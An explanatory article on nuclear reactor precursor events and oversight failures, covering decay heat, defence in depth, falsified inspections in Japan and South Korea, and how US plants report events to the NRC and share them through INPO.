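# Nuclear precursor incidents and oversight failures: how warnings were recorded, passed on, scored and acted on

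## How a reactor core is protected and what counts as a warning

In nuclear safety, a precursor is an event at a power plant that removed part of the protection against core damage but did not cause it. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheated badly enough to rupture or melt, usually because the plant had lost its cooling. The best-known cases of core damage are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Precursors are far more common, and most of the public never hears of them. In many of them, the owner loses a few days of electricity generation or nothing at all.

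Precursors matter because core damage is too rare to learn from by itself. In the summer of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator since January 1975, began a programme to search plants' event reports for precursors and estimate how close each one came to core damage. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits the programme with pioneering the field, though he helped build its models and so is not a neutral judge. To make a plant safer, somebody has to record the event honestly, somebody else has to understand it, and a company or regulator has to spend money or shut the plant. Judging whether they did so well takes some engineering, most of which follows from the fact that the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor is shut down.

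### Why the fuel needs cooling after shutdown

All power reactors in the United States and Japan use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the fuel is usually uranium dioxide pellets about a centimetre long, inside zirconium-alloy tubes about four metres long. The tube wall, or cladding, is the first barrier that keeps radioactive material in. Bundles of these tubes, together with the control rods, make up the core, which sits in a thick steel pressure vessel. The containment, a shell of steel or of concrete about a metre thick, surrounds the vessel.

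Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them fully stops the fission chain reaction. A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid insertion of all the rods after instruments or an operator detect something abnormal. An expected disturbance in which the rods fail to shut the reactor down is called an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), and such events are part of the history of precursors.

A successful scram ends fission but leaves the core full of unstable fragments from the uranium atoms that have already split. These go on decaying, and the decay gives off heat. A formula in BYU's *Lecture 17 notes*, teaching material from Brigham Young University in Utah, expresses this decay heat as a share of full power:

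P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year's operation, the formula gives about 6.4% of full power at one second, 1.1% at one hour and 0.5% at one day. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so its core still produces about 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day. The heat at one hour is enough to boil away about 50 tonnes of water per hour.

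Published figures differ a little. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a handbook text from the US Department of Energy, gives rounder, higher figures of roughly 7% at shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (Yoshida, 2011) starts from about 6.5% and shows the heat falling to a tenth of that after eight hours, which fits the lower set. The exact value depends on how long the reactor had been running and at what power. In every case the heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly, so the first hours are the most dangerous, and the fuel still needs some cooling years later.

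If cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils down and exposes the tops of the fuel rods. The hot zirconium in the rods then reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel begins to melt. Preventing this requires keeping the fuel covered with water, even after the control rods have been inserted.

### Two kinds of reactor and their cooling systems

The two common reactor designs differ in where the steam for the turbine comes from. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core at about 7 megapascals (some seventy times atmospheric pressure) and 285°C, and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A pressurised-water reactor holds its water at about twice that pressure, so it stays liquid at 315°C. The hot water passes through a heat exchanger called a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine.

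Feedwater replaces the water that has boiled off. It goes into the reactor vessel in a boiling-water reactor and to the steam generators in a pressurised-water reactor. If a pressurised-water reactor loses its main feedwater, water still covers the core, but the steam generators can boil dry and stop removing its heat. Auxiliary feedwater pumps are there to prevent this by supplying the steam generators with water from a storage tank.

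If heat still builds up, the pressure in the reactor coolant rises, and a pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) opens to relieve it. The valve sits on the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water controls the pressure of the whole coolant system. If the PORV fails to close again, coolant drains out through it. Operators can stop the loss by shutting a block valve just upstream, if they know the PORV is open. The NRC's training text *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)* describes emergency pumps that start automatically when pressure drops too far and replace the lost coolant by forcing water in at high pressure. This is high-pressure injection, one part of the emergency core cooling system. Other pumps in that system move far more water but only work once the pressure is low.

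Boiling-water reactors meet the same needs with different equipment. Safety relief valves discharge steam into a large pool of water, which condenses it. The valves open mechanically above a preset pressure, and operators can also open them to lower the pressure enough for the low-pressure pumps to work. At high pressure, the plant relies on pumps that run on the reactor's own steam. The reactor core isolation cooling system replaces water that boils away. The high-pressure coolant injection system has about seven times the flow and can also replace water lost through a small broken pipe. Instead of the smaller pump, some older plants have an isolation condenser, which is a raised tank of cool water. Steam condenses as it passes through the tank, and the resulting water runs back down by gravity.

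Nearly everything else needs electricity, and a reactor that has scrammed generates none. A plant normally takes alternating current from the grid over several independent lines. Engineers call this offsite power. If the lines fail, diesel generators on the site should start within a minute. Each reactor has at least two, with fuel for several days. If the diesels also fail, batteries can run a few valves, instruments and lights for about eight hours, but they cannot drive the big pumps.

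Station blackout is the loss of both offsite power and the plant's own emergency alternating-current power. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix D* names three systems in boiling-water reactors that can still cool the core during a blackout: the isolation condenser and the two steam-driven pumps. These systems provide time, usually hours, to restore power.

### Defence in depth, and how one fault defeats it

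This equipment reflects a single idea, defence in depth, which the nuclear industry took from the military. The NRC's *Defense in depth* glossary entry describes it as the use of several independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on any one of them, however robust. The NRC (2016) traces the phrase to the trenches of the First World War and its nuclear use to a 1957 report by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. The commission argued then that even the destruction of a core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. Later lists of the layers run from preventing accidents, through safety systems and containment, to emergency plans and building plants away from cities. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used or defined the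 term consistently.

Redundancy is the same idea on a smaller scale. Where one pump would do, install two. Suppose that each fails to start once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in ten thousand demands. Two rather ordinary pumps have made one very good system. The whole gain rests on the word "independent".

Now assume, purely for illustration, that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps at once. It might be a flood in the room they share, a bad batch of the same part, or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each pump, still coincide only by chance:

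0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

That is about once in 925 demands, nearly eleven times as often as before. A third pump hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three, because the probability of losing them all stays at about one in a thousand. If failures were independent, it would be one in a million. Even if only one failure in a hundred had a shared cause, two pumps would fail together twice as often as they would if all failures were independent.

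Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it can make a fault in one component more serious than it looks. One broken pump may be as serious as two if whatever broke it is also affecting the other, and nobody can tell whether it is until they have found the cause.

The usual remedy for failures with a shared cause is diversity, such as backing up an electric pump with a steam-driven one. This protects only against causes that someone anticipated. For example, the National Research Council describes an isolation condenser system at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 with two separate trains of equipment, neither of which needs electricity once its valves are open. Yet if battery power fails, a protective circuit shuts the valves in both trains. Designers gave the isolation cooling pump a similar circuit to stop leakage if its pipe broke, so a loss of battery power can disable that pump too.

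The same problem can affect reference data as well as machinery. Japanese and American bodies developed their standard decay-heat curves separately, and the two agree closely. But Yoshida warns that both rest on the same measurements, so they could share the same error.

### Precursors, near misses and accidents

When protection is layered, one layer can fail while the others hold, and nothing seems wrong from outside the plant. Most terms for warnings exist to describe this situation.

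An initiating event is a disturbance that the plant has to respond to, such as a reactor trip, a loss of offsite power or a coolant leak. A degraded condition is a period in which protective equipment would not have worked properly, or at all, but no such disturbance occurred. The NRC's web page on its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* makes this distinction, which determines what the staff calculate. They estimate the chance that an initiating event would have led to core damage, while for a degraded condition they estimate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage over the time it lasted.

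In a hypothetical case, a maintenance crew at a pressurised-water reactor shuts the valves on all the auxiliary feedwater lines and forgets to reopen them. The plant runs normally for two weeks, but it has a degraded condition throughout. If an inspector finds the closed valves during that time, the fault is caught before any initiating event occurs. If main feedwater fails first, the reactor scrams and the auxiliary pumps start, but no water arrives. The plant has now had an initiating event, the loss of main feedwater, on top of a degraded condition. Preventing fuel damage now depends on high-pressure injection or on the operators finding the closed valves in time. The event is a precursor if one of these works, and an accident if neither does and the fuel overheats.

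The NRC released the first report of the precursor programme in 1982. As Sattison quotes it, the report described precursors as "important elements in a chain of events" that could end in core damage. They may be infrequent initiating events, or equipment failures that would have led to core damage in combination with something else. Precursors are easy to argue about because that "something else" is hypothetical, and a plant manager can truthfully reply that it did not happen.

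"Near miss" is an everyday term for anything that came close to harm, with no agreed measure of how close. "Precursor" is narrower. The American programme counts only events above a set probability of core damage, and since 1988 its threshold has excluded plain reactor trips in which all the safety equipment worked. A precursor does not imply that anyone broke a rule. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), equipment that was out of service for routine testing counts towards the risk just as a broken pump does. Conversely, a company can commit a serious violation, such as forging an inspection record, without any immediate effect on the core.

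### Who has to act, and in what order

The licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, runs the plant and has primary responsibility for its safety. It buys the reactor from a vendor, such as General Electric, which developed the boiling-water design, or Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the pressurised-water reactors at Three Mile Island. The vendor often knows more than any single customer about how its reactors fail, because it hears from several. A government regulator grants the licence, inspects the plant and can order it to shut down. The American regulator, the NRC, keeps resident inspectors at each site. Japan set up a new regulator after 2011. Operators also inspect one another and share reports of events through industry bodies, INPO in the United States and WANO worldwide.

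Most of these parties have to handle a warning before it changes anything. The steps below may happen in a different order. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether a plant can run before anyone has scored the event. But a failure at any step can waste the work done at the others.

1. Record what happened, truthfully, at the plant. Cases: falsified inspections in Japan and falsified parts certificates in South Korea.
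2. Report it to the regulator. Case: the licensee event report (LER), which American plants must file after specified events.
3. Pass it on to other plants with the same equipment, in a form that their operators can use. Case: a stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, in 1977, and the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.
4. Score it, so that the few events that came close to core damage stand out from the many that did not. Case: the NRC's precursor programme.
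5. Recognise the cause, and above all whether it can strike again or disable the backup as well. Case: the reactor trips at Salem, in New Jersey, in 1983.
6. Decide whether the plant may keep running while the question is still open. Case: Davis-Besse again, in 2001 and 2002, over a different fault.
7. Make a rule, if the weakness exists at more than one plant. Case: the Browns Ferry fire in Alabama in 1975.
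8. Verify that plants keep the rule and still match the design on which their licence rests. Cases: Millstone in Connecticut and Maine Yankee, both in the 1990s.
9. Anticipate the hazard that has not struck yet, where the warning is a calculation or a geological finding and there is no event to report. Case: the tsunami warnings before Fukushima Daiichi.

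## Keeping honest records: falsified inspections and certificates in Japan and Korea

Regulators see little of a nuclear plant's equipment themselves and rely mostly on records. Nobody can report, score or fix a fault that a false record hides. The best-documented falsifications come from Japan and South Korea, though the owner of Davis-Besse also gave its regulator inaccurate statements.

In the 1990s, employees of a General Electric (GE) subsidiary often inspected equipment for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). They examined the parts inside the reactor vessel during the shutdowns that the law required about once a year, and reported their findings in English. TEPCO's maintenance sections kept a report in Japanese. According to the Government of Japan's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2004), government inspectors checked only the equipment most important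 to safety and left the rest to the company.

A parts certificate is based on a laboratory test of a sample, for instance one that exposes a cable to the conditions of a coolant leak. The supplier sends the paperwork with the parts, and the plant's owner accepts both. South Korea required a warranty from one of 12 international organisations recognised by its government, according to Power Magazine.

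Either kind of record can be falsified or withheld at any handover. In the cases below, a customer had a contractor's report rewritten, staff rigged a test that inspectors attended, a laboratory employee invented a result, suppliers forged certificates, and two plant managers hid an event.

### TEPCO's cracked core shrouds

On 29 August 2002, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), announced 29 cases in which TEPCO might have falsified or hidden inspection findings. Many of the findings were cracks in core shrouds, the metal cylinders that surround the fuel inside the vessels of boiling-water reactors, guide cooling water through the core and help to keep it flooded in an accident. In its *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002), TEPCO judged 16 of the 29 cases improper, after interviewing about 70 people and comparing GE's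 English documents with its own. Nine of the 16 concerned shrouds, each in a different reactor.

TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* gives the details. Staff usually left the cracks out of the Japanese report, although GE had included them in the English one. In 1998 an anonymous tip brought ministry inspectors to Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English version too, so that the two would match, and someone placed a metal plate to hide the cracks on the old shroud. At Unit 1, staff clamped a cracked pipe in the core spray, an emergency cooling system, and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them. When the company did report cracks, it sometimes changed the date. For example, it told the ministry that cracks found in September 1996 had been found in November.

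The allegation that eventually exposed all this reached the ministry in July 2000, from a former employee of the inspection contractor. It was the first made through a month-old whistleblowing system. The public heard about it two years later. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, the ministry telephoned TEPCO on 4 July 2000 and asked it to check the story, TEPCO replied in writing the next day, and the two exchanged questions and answers for most of two years. In effect, the regulator asked the accused company to search its own files. The Government of Japan blames the delay on poorly kept records and on the events being about ten years old. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reports, citing unnamed sources, that TEPCO had also destroyed records and repaired the equipment in question.

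The case widened in May 2002, when GE told TEPCO of 24 more suspect cases and TEPCO learned that NISA had asked GE for the details. GE's files were a second set of records that TEPCO did not fully control. Four days after NISA's announcement, TEPCO said its chairman, its president and three other senior figures would resign.

NISA concluded that the cracks posed no immediate danger, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, agreed after its own review. Both may well have been right, but for years the only people making that judgement had been those who wanted the reactors back on line. Cracking in nine shrouds also suggests a shared cause, and by hiding it TEPCO kept that evidence from other operators of similar reactors.

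### The argument that the rule was to blame

TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* explains the problems partly by criticizing regulation. It says maintenance staff cared most about finishing each inspection on schedule. The technical standards dated from when the plant was commissioned, nobody was sure which problems they had to report, and the regulator could take a long time to approve a new repair method. Staff gradually came to believe they could stay silent about anything that did not affect safety.

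Hideo Kobayashi, an engineer at Yokohama National University, explains in *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant* that Japan applied its manufacturing standard to reactors already in service. In a factory, it makes sense to check only whether a weld has a defect, and to repair it if so. In a working reactor, some cracking is expected, and engineers can measure a crack, estimate its growth and work out whether the part will stay strong enough until the next inspection. The United States had had a code for this since 1972. Japan's rules did not recognise such an evaluation, so in principle any crack, however small, required repair or replacement. According to Kobayashi, engineers who thought the rule irrational ignored it.

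This is partly true. Japan introduced an evaluation code after the scandal, and NISA had used it three times by February 2003, according to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003). In the third case, NISA allowed the Onagawa 1 reactor to run with unrepaired cracks in its shroud after concluding that they would not become a hazard within five years. Other companies had also left cracks unreported under the old rule, so the pressure was not unique to TEPCO.

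Yet NISA found no falsified inspection records at those other companies. The rule can explain why engineers kept quiet, but not the black paint. TEPCO also didn't hide every crack, since it replaced cracked bolts in the shroud head at several reactors and told the ministry. Bolts are presumably far easier to replace than a shroud, so the trouble that disclosure would bring may have mattered more than the logic of the rule.

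The leak-test case is even harder to blame on the rule. To test a containment, staff fill it with pressurised air and measure how quickly the air escapes. Five outside lawyers reported in TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team* that someone had fed extra air into the containment of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 during tests in 1991 and 1992 to make the leak look smaller. They found that someone had also put a board into a pipe for the 1992 test to block the leak from a faulty valve. Nuclear Engineering International repeats reports that the containment was losing 2% of its air a day, against a limit of 0.45%, and that the tampering lowered the reading to 0.12%.

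The test had a clear numerical limit, government inspectors attended it, and the barrier was apparently leaking at more than four times the permitted rate, so neither an unclear threshold nor a harmless crack explains the deception. Both rigged tests also came before the earliest of the nine shroud cases, which doesn't fit the idea that staff learned to hide trivial cracks and then moved on to serious faults. Kobayashi himself says the true cause was weak quality assurance, not the engineers' view of the rule. He also points out that the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers had published an evaluation code in 2000, and that a government committee had backed its use in July 2002, a month before the scandal broke. The rule probably still mattered, because it gave people a respectable reason for concealing faults, which some of them would have done anyway.

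*Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal* (Kuroda, 2004) reports that a newspaper, not an inspector, brought the leak test to light. NISA suspended Unit 1 for a year and demanded leak tests on all of TEPCO's containments. TEPCO had hidden faults for years to save time, but by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut.

### The reforms of 2003 and the event at Shika

In October 2003, the inspections that companies had run at their own discretion became a legal duty, required at least every 13 months. Companies had to evaluate cracks under the new code, keep the results and report them. A new body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, reviewed how companies carried out their inspections, choosing items at random and without notice. Parliament raised the maximum corporate fine to 100 times the fine for an individual, and NISA tightened its protection of whistleblowers.

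In late 2006 another company, Chugoku Electric, turned out to have falsified data at a hydroelectric station, and the ministry ordered power companies to search their past records. According to the official 2007 report, which is on the Nuclear Regulation Authority's website, 12 companies disclosed 316 cases of falsification or faulty procedure, 98 of them nuclear. TEPCO alone found nearly 200 falsifications dating from 1977 to 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. In one case, in 1992, staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa faked the operation of an emergency cooling pump that had failed during a government inspection. TEPCO's cases predate the reforms, so they are not evidence that the reforms failed. They do show how narrow the 2002 inquiry was, since it began from a list that GE supplied. The time limit for prosecution had also passed, which may have made it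 easier to disclose the cases.

The worst disclosure came from Hokuriku Electric. On 18 June 1999, during an inspection of Shika Unit 1, three of the reactor's 89 control rods slipped out of position, starting a chain reaction that lasted 15 minutes. According to CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, the lids of both the reactor vessel and the containment were off, so two of the usual barriers were open. The plant manager decided not to tell the government, and the plant kept no records of the event. Hokuriku later calculated that the power had spiked without damaging the fuel. The event was rated 2 on the international event scale, which runs from 1 to 7 (World Nuclear News, *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*).

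Other operators could have used the information that Hokuriku hid about the event at Shika. TEPCO had seen control rods slip at Fukushima Daini in 1993 and changed its procedure there without telling other plants. Japan Press Weekly (2007) argues that sharing information about such events could have prevented the one at Shika. Rods slipped again at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2000, a year after the Shika event.

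Better evidence on the reforms themselves comes from 2011. About ten days before the earthquake of 11 March, TEPCO told NISA that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks* reports that nobody had examined one electrical board for 11 years, and that inspectors had faked records to make cursory checks look thorough. The 11-year lapse began before the reforms and continued after them. This failure was separate from TEPCO's handling of its tsunami estimates, but it suggests that a legal duty to inspect and keep records had not been enough to make the records true.

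### South Korea: a hidden blackout, forged certificates and bad cables

The state-owned company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) ran all 23 of South Korea's reactors in 2012. On 9 February that year, its oldest reactor, Kori 1, was shut for refuelling, with one of its two emergency diesel generators out for maintenance. A mistake during an electrical test cut the plant off from the grid. The other diesel failed to start because of a fault in its air starting system, according to Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*. The resulting station blackout lasted 12 minutes.

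The fuel was still producing decay heat. Takano, writing for CNIC, reports that the coolant temperature rose from 36.9°C to 58.3°C. At that rate, the water would have reached 100°C in a little over 20 more minutes. Plant staff restored grid power well before then, and a third diesel generator was available for manual starting, so the plant still had some protection during this precursor.

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission found that the plant's chief then ordered a cover-up. *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* mentions that he was due for a transfer to head office. For about a month, the regulator did not know that an emergency diesel generator had failed when the plant needed it. KHNP dismissed the plant's chief, and the company's chief executive resigned. The commission kept the reactor shut for inspections and approved its restart in July, according to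 World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart*.

In November 2012 the South Korean government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 certificates covering 7,682 items delivered since 2003. At least five reactors had received the items, and KHNP stopped two of them, Yonggwang 5 and 6, to replace the parts. These were fuses, cooling fans and power switches of kinds also used in other industries, according to Industrial Info Resources' *South Korean Power Shutdowns Caused by Uncertified Nuclear Parts*. The minister responsible called them "non-core" and said they could not cause an accident. That assurance could not replace the evidence of quality that genuine certificates would have provided, although the forgeries did not show that any part was defective.

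The 2013 cable case differed because tests showed that the product itself was deficient. After a tip-off, investigators found that an employee of a Korean testing institute had forged results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. Kim (2013) reported in *The Korea Times* that six reactors each had about five kilometres of the cable. The regulator halted two reactors and stopped two more from starting as planned, which left 10 of the country's 23 offline. The cables had failed nine of 12 tests for a loss-of-coolant accident, according to Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013). If redundant systems use the same deficient cable, they could all fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

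The government then checked old paperwork in bulk. World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents at 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more, five of them under construction, or roughly one in a hundred in each group. Prosecutors indicted a former KHNP chief executive and a vice-president of its parent company, among others.

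The government also hired the British firm Lloyd's Register to review certificates for two years (Finlayson, 2013, *South Korea Selects Lloyd's Register to Review Possible Forged Nuclear Certificates*). An outside reviewer has less reason to overlook a forgery than a company that needs its reactors running. But reviewing documents can only establish whether they are genuine. Cables still have to be tested to see whether they work, and the country's own testing institute had been part of the problem.

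### Hamaoka and the reliance on tip-offs

Japan's latest case concerns how Chubu Electric estimated the strongest earthquake shaking that its Hamaoka plant, on the Pacific coast, must withstand. The company needed the estimate to restart Units 3 and 4, which had been offline since 2011. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA, that it had taken 20 possible earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. In September 2023 the authority approved the resulting figure of 1,200 gal, an acceleration about 1.2 times that of gravity.

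In February 2025 a whistleblower told the authority that Chubu might have used data other than what it had presented, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The authority suspended its review that December, and its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the data a fabrication in January 2026. Chubu said it had used undisclosed methods since at least 2018 and had deliberately chosen waves other than the average ones, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026).

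Tip-offs had also started the TEPCO shroud inquiry and the Korean cable investigation. Official reviewers had approved the Hamaoka figure, and official inspectors had attended the rigged leak tests. On this record, protecting people who report wrongdoing has done at least as much good as adding inspections, though it depends on someone being willing to speak and on the regulator then securing the evidence quickly. On 1 July 2026 the authority's staff reported that Chubu had continued the fraud after the investigation began. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the company had also overwritten data. The authority ordered an inquiry into whether Chubu's executives were involved.

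## Reporting events and sharing them between plants

An honest record at one plant helps other plants only if someone reports it and someone else reads the report. In the United States, reporting through the NRC is compulsory and mostly public. The industry also has a private channel, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The earlier hypothetical case, in which a maintenance crew left the auxiliary feedwater valves shut for two weeks, shows how the public channel works.

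### From the control room to the regulator

If an inspector finds the valves closed, the shift supervisor has them reopened and enters the time of discovery in the control-room log, because the reporting deadlines run from then. Someone also files the fault in the plant's corrective action programme, an internal system for recording problems of every size, typically thousands a year. Managers rank each entry by seriousness, and NRC quality rules require the company to find the cause of the serious problems and prevent a repeat. The NRC's resident inspectors can read these entries, so they may know about the valves before the plant phones the NRC.

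The company then works out what it must report to the NRC. Section 50.72 of the federal nuclear regulations governs telephone calls, and section 50.73 governs the written licensee event report (LER). The main deadlines below come from *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

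| Deadline | Main events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, by telephone | Declaring an emergency; deliberately departing from the technical specifications to protect the public |
| 4 hours, by telephone | An unplanned scram of a running reactor; emergency cooling water entering the reactor; starting a shutdown that the technical specifications require; an event that calls for a news release |
| 8 hours, by telephone | A seriously degraded plant; a fault that could have prevented a safety function; an unplanned start of auxiliary feedwater, emergency diesels or similar systems |
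| 60 days, in writing | Many of the same events, plus operation that the technical specifications prohibited, and single causes that disabled two trains of equipment |

Technical specifications are the operating limits attached to a plant's licence, including how long the plant may run with a given pump or generator out of service.

The company must report the shut valves by telephone within eight hours, because the plant could not have relied on auxiliary feedwater to remove decay heat. If somebody had reopened the valves before anyone noticed the mistake, the company would still have to file an LER but would not have to call on that ground, since the telephone rule covers only faults that are still present when they are discovered. If main feedwater had failed while the valves were shut and the reactor had scrammed, the limit would be four hours, or one hour if the company declared an emergency.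 During an event, the company must also keep the NRC informed of anything that gets worse and of "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

An NRC duty officer takes the call. The agency normally enters the report in a database, emails its specialists and posts the report on its public website by the next business day, according to *Proposed Rule*, a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners (Furstenau, 2024).

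The LER must be clear to a reader who understands nuclear plants but is unfamiliar with this one. It gives the cause of each failure if known, the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, the circumstances of any human error, and what other equipment could have done the same job. It also lists similar past events that the company knows of, but only at the same plant, so someone else has to notice when another plant has had the same problem. Idaho National Laboratory reads LERs for the NRC and, according to NRC figures, screens out about 85% of them when it first sorts them for possible precursors.

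### What a plant can leave out

If one auxiliary feedwater pump fails a routine test, the others work, and the crew repairs the failed pump within the time the technical specifications allow, the company normally doesn't have to make a call or file an LER. Both rules exempt the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the job. The LER rule also exempts a late test if the equipment then passes, and generally any event discovered more than three years after it happened.

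The exemption for single failures is sensible because parts break all the time, redundancy exists to cope with that, and a regulator flooded with reports of broken pumps might overlook the important one. The rule also covers common-cause failure. A company must report a single cause that disabled two independent trains in one system, or one train in each of several systems. It need not report a shared dependency among different systems if the dependency is an expected consequence of the approved design.

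These clauses work only if someone has found the cause of a failure. An engineer who attributes a pump failure to chance has nothing to report under them, even if the pump next to it has the same defect. If two plants each had one isolated failure of the same pump model, neither would have to write an LER. A separate duty to report defects, listed on the NRC's *Reporting Requirements* page, partly fills this gap and also applies to suppliers. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures from its members, which helps in part, but its database is closed to the public.

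### What other plants have to do about it

If the NRC thinks an event matters to other plants, it can send their licensees a generic communication. An information notice describes the problem, and the NRC expects licensees to consider whether it applies to their plants, but they need not reply or change anything. The NRC can use a generic letter to request information or action on a technical problem, and it usually requires a written answer. It uses bulletins in the same way for more urgent matters.

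Even a bulletin does not compel a repair. The licensee must answer, but it may propose something different or explain why it thinks the work is unnecessary. To require the work, the NRC needs an order, a licence condition or a new rule. The NRC can therefore circulate a warning much faster than it can make anyone act on it, which is reasonable while the facts are uncertain. It also means that warning every plant in the country may not make any of them safer.

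### Reporting before 1979 and the office that followed

Plants already reported many events before the accident at Three Mile Island. Each plant's technical specifications defined its "reportable occurrences", so the list varied between plants. Notice to the NRC could also be slow. When a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse at about 9:30 p.m. on a Saturday in September 1977, the NRC's regional office did not hear of it until 8:45 the next morning.

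In September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, issued *Review of Licensee Event Reports (1976–1978)*. Denton (1980), then the NRC's head of reactor regulation, sent it to a member of the public who had asked about earlier accidents, along with draft extracts from the NRC's special inquiry into Three Mile Island. The inquiry found that the industry and the NRC had assessed events almost entirely as hardware problems and had shown little interest in what the operators saw or did. A report could therefore describe a broken valve accurately but omit why the crew had misread their instruments. The present rule on licensee event reports, which dates from 1983, replaced the separate plant lists and requires an account of human errors.

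The NRC also set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to study events across all plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had warned about small coolant leaks before the accident. The office was separate from the staff who licensed reactors. This mattered because someone who has approved a design has a reason to see the next fault in it as an isolated case.

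In 1998 the commissioners approved a plan to streamline the office's functions. The NRC dissolved the office in 1999 and moved its precursor programme to the research office. The commissioners wanted the work to stay independent of licensing, but they told the research office not to spend scarce resources on low-risk events. That saves money, but it's hard to know which events those are before studying them. No single office now works only on operating experience.

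### Proposals to cut the telephone calls

The first telephone rule, in 1980, gave plants one hour to report any of 12 types of event. The NRC amended it in 1983, 1992 and 2000, dropping some categories and allowing more time for others, according to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, petitioned the NRC to abolish all the required calls except those for emergencies.

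The NRC's staff proposed a smaller cut in 2024. Furstenau's paper lists six types of call to remove, including those about emergency cooling water entering the reactor, the unplanned start of a safety system, and a fault that could have prevented a safety function. Plants would still have to call the NRC about a scram or serious degradation of the plant, and the text of the rule would not change.

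The best argument for the cut is that most of these calls don't need a same-day response. Resident inspectors are already on site, and the LER follows. Companies told the NRC (2021) that losing the calls would not hurt them, since they learn mainly from LERs, inspection reports, generic communications and INPO's database. Saving money is a weaker argument, because the NRC estimated a net benefit of only $3.7 million over the life of the rule. By its figures, the industry's share is about $1.7 million, spread over every plant in the country.

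Furstenau acknowledges that NRC headquarters and the public would learn of some events later than they do now. One staff member formally objected that the cut went against the agency's principle of openness and would shift work onto resident inspectors, which the commissioners had forbidden. Another suggested keeping the calls about safety systems but giving companies more than eight hours to make them. That seems the better compromise, because a company could finish its first checks before calling and the event would still appear on the public website within days.

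In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC then merged the telephone rule into a wider package on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, with a final version planned for 23 November 2026 (NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). In July 2026 all six types of call were still in the regulations. A separate security proposal would also revise event notifications (ANS's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026). By early September the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules that the order required (Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

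### INPO, WANO and the international system

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had just urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies saw that another accident at any one plant might put them all out of business. They also hoped to avoid heavier regulation.

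INPO's analysts review event reports from the United States and abroad, and send members notices about the important ones. The most serious notices include recommendations. INPO also evaluates each plant about every two years, with a team that includes staff from other companies. The team spends roughly two weeks watching crews and checking, among other things, whether the plant has carried out those recommendations. These checks can make a notice from INPO, a private body, harder to ignore than an information notice from the regulator.

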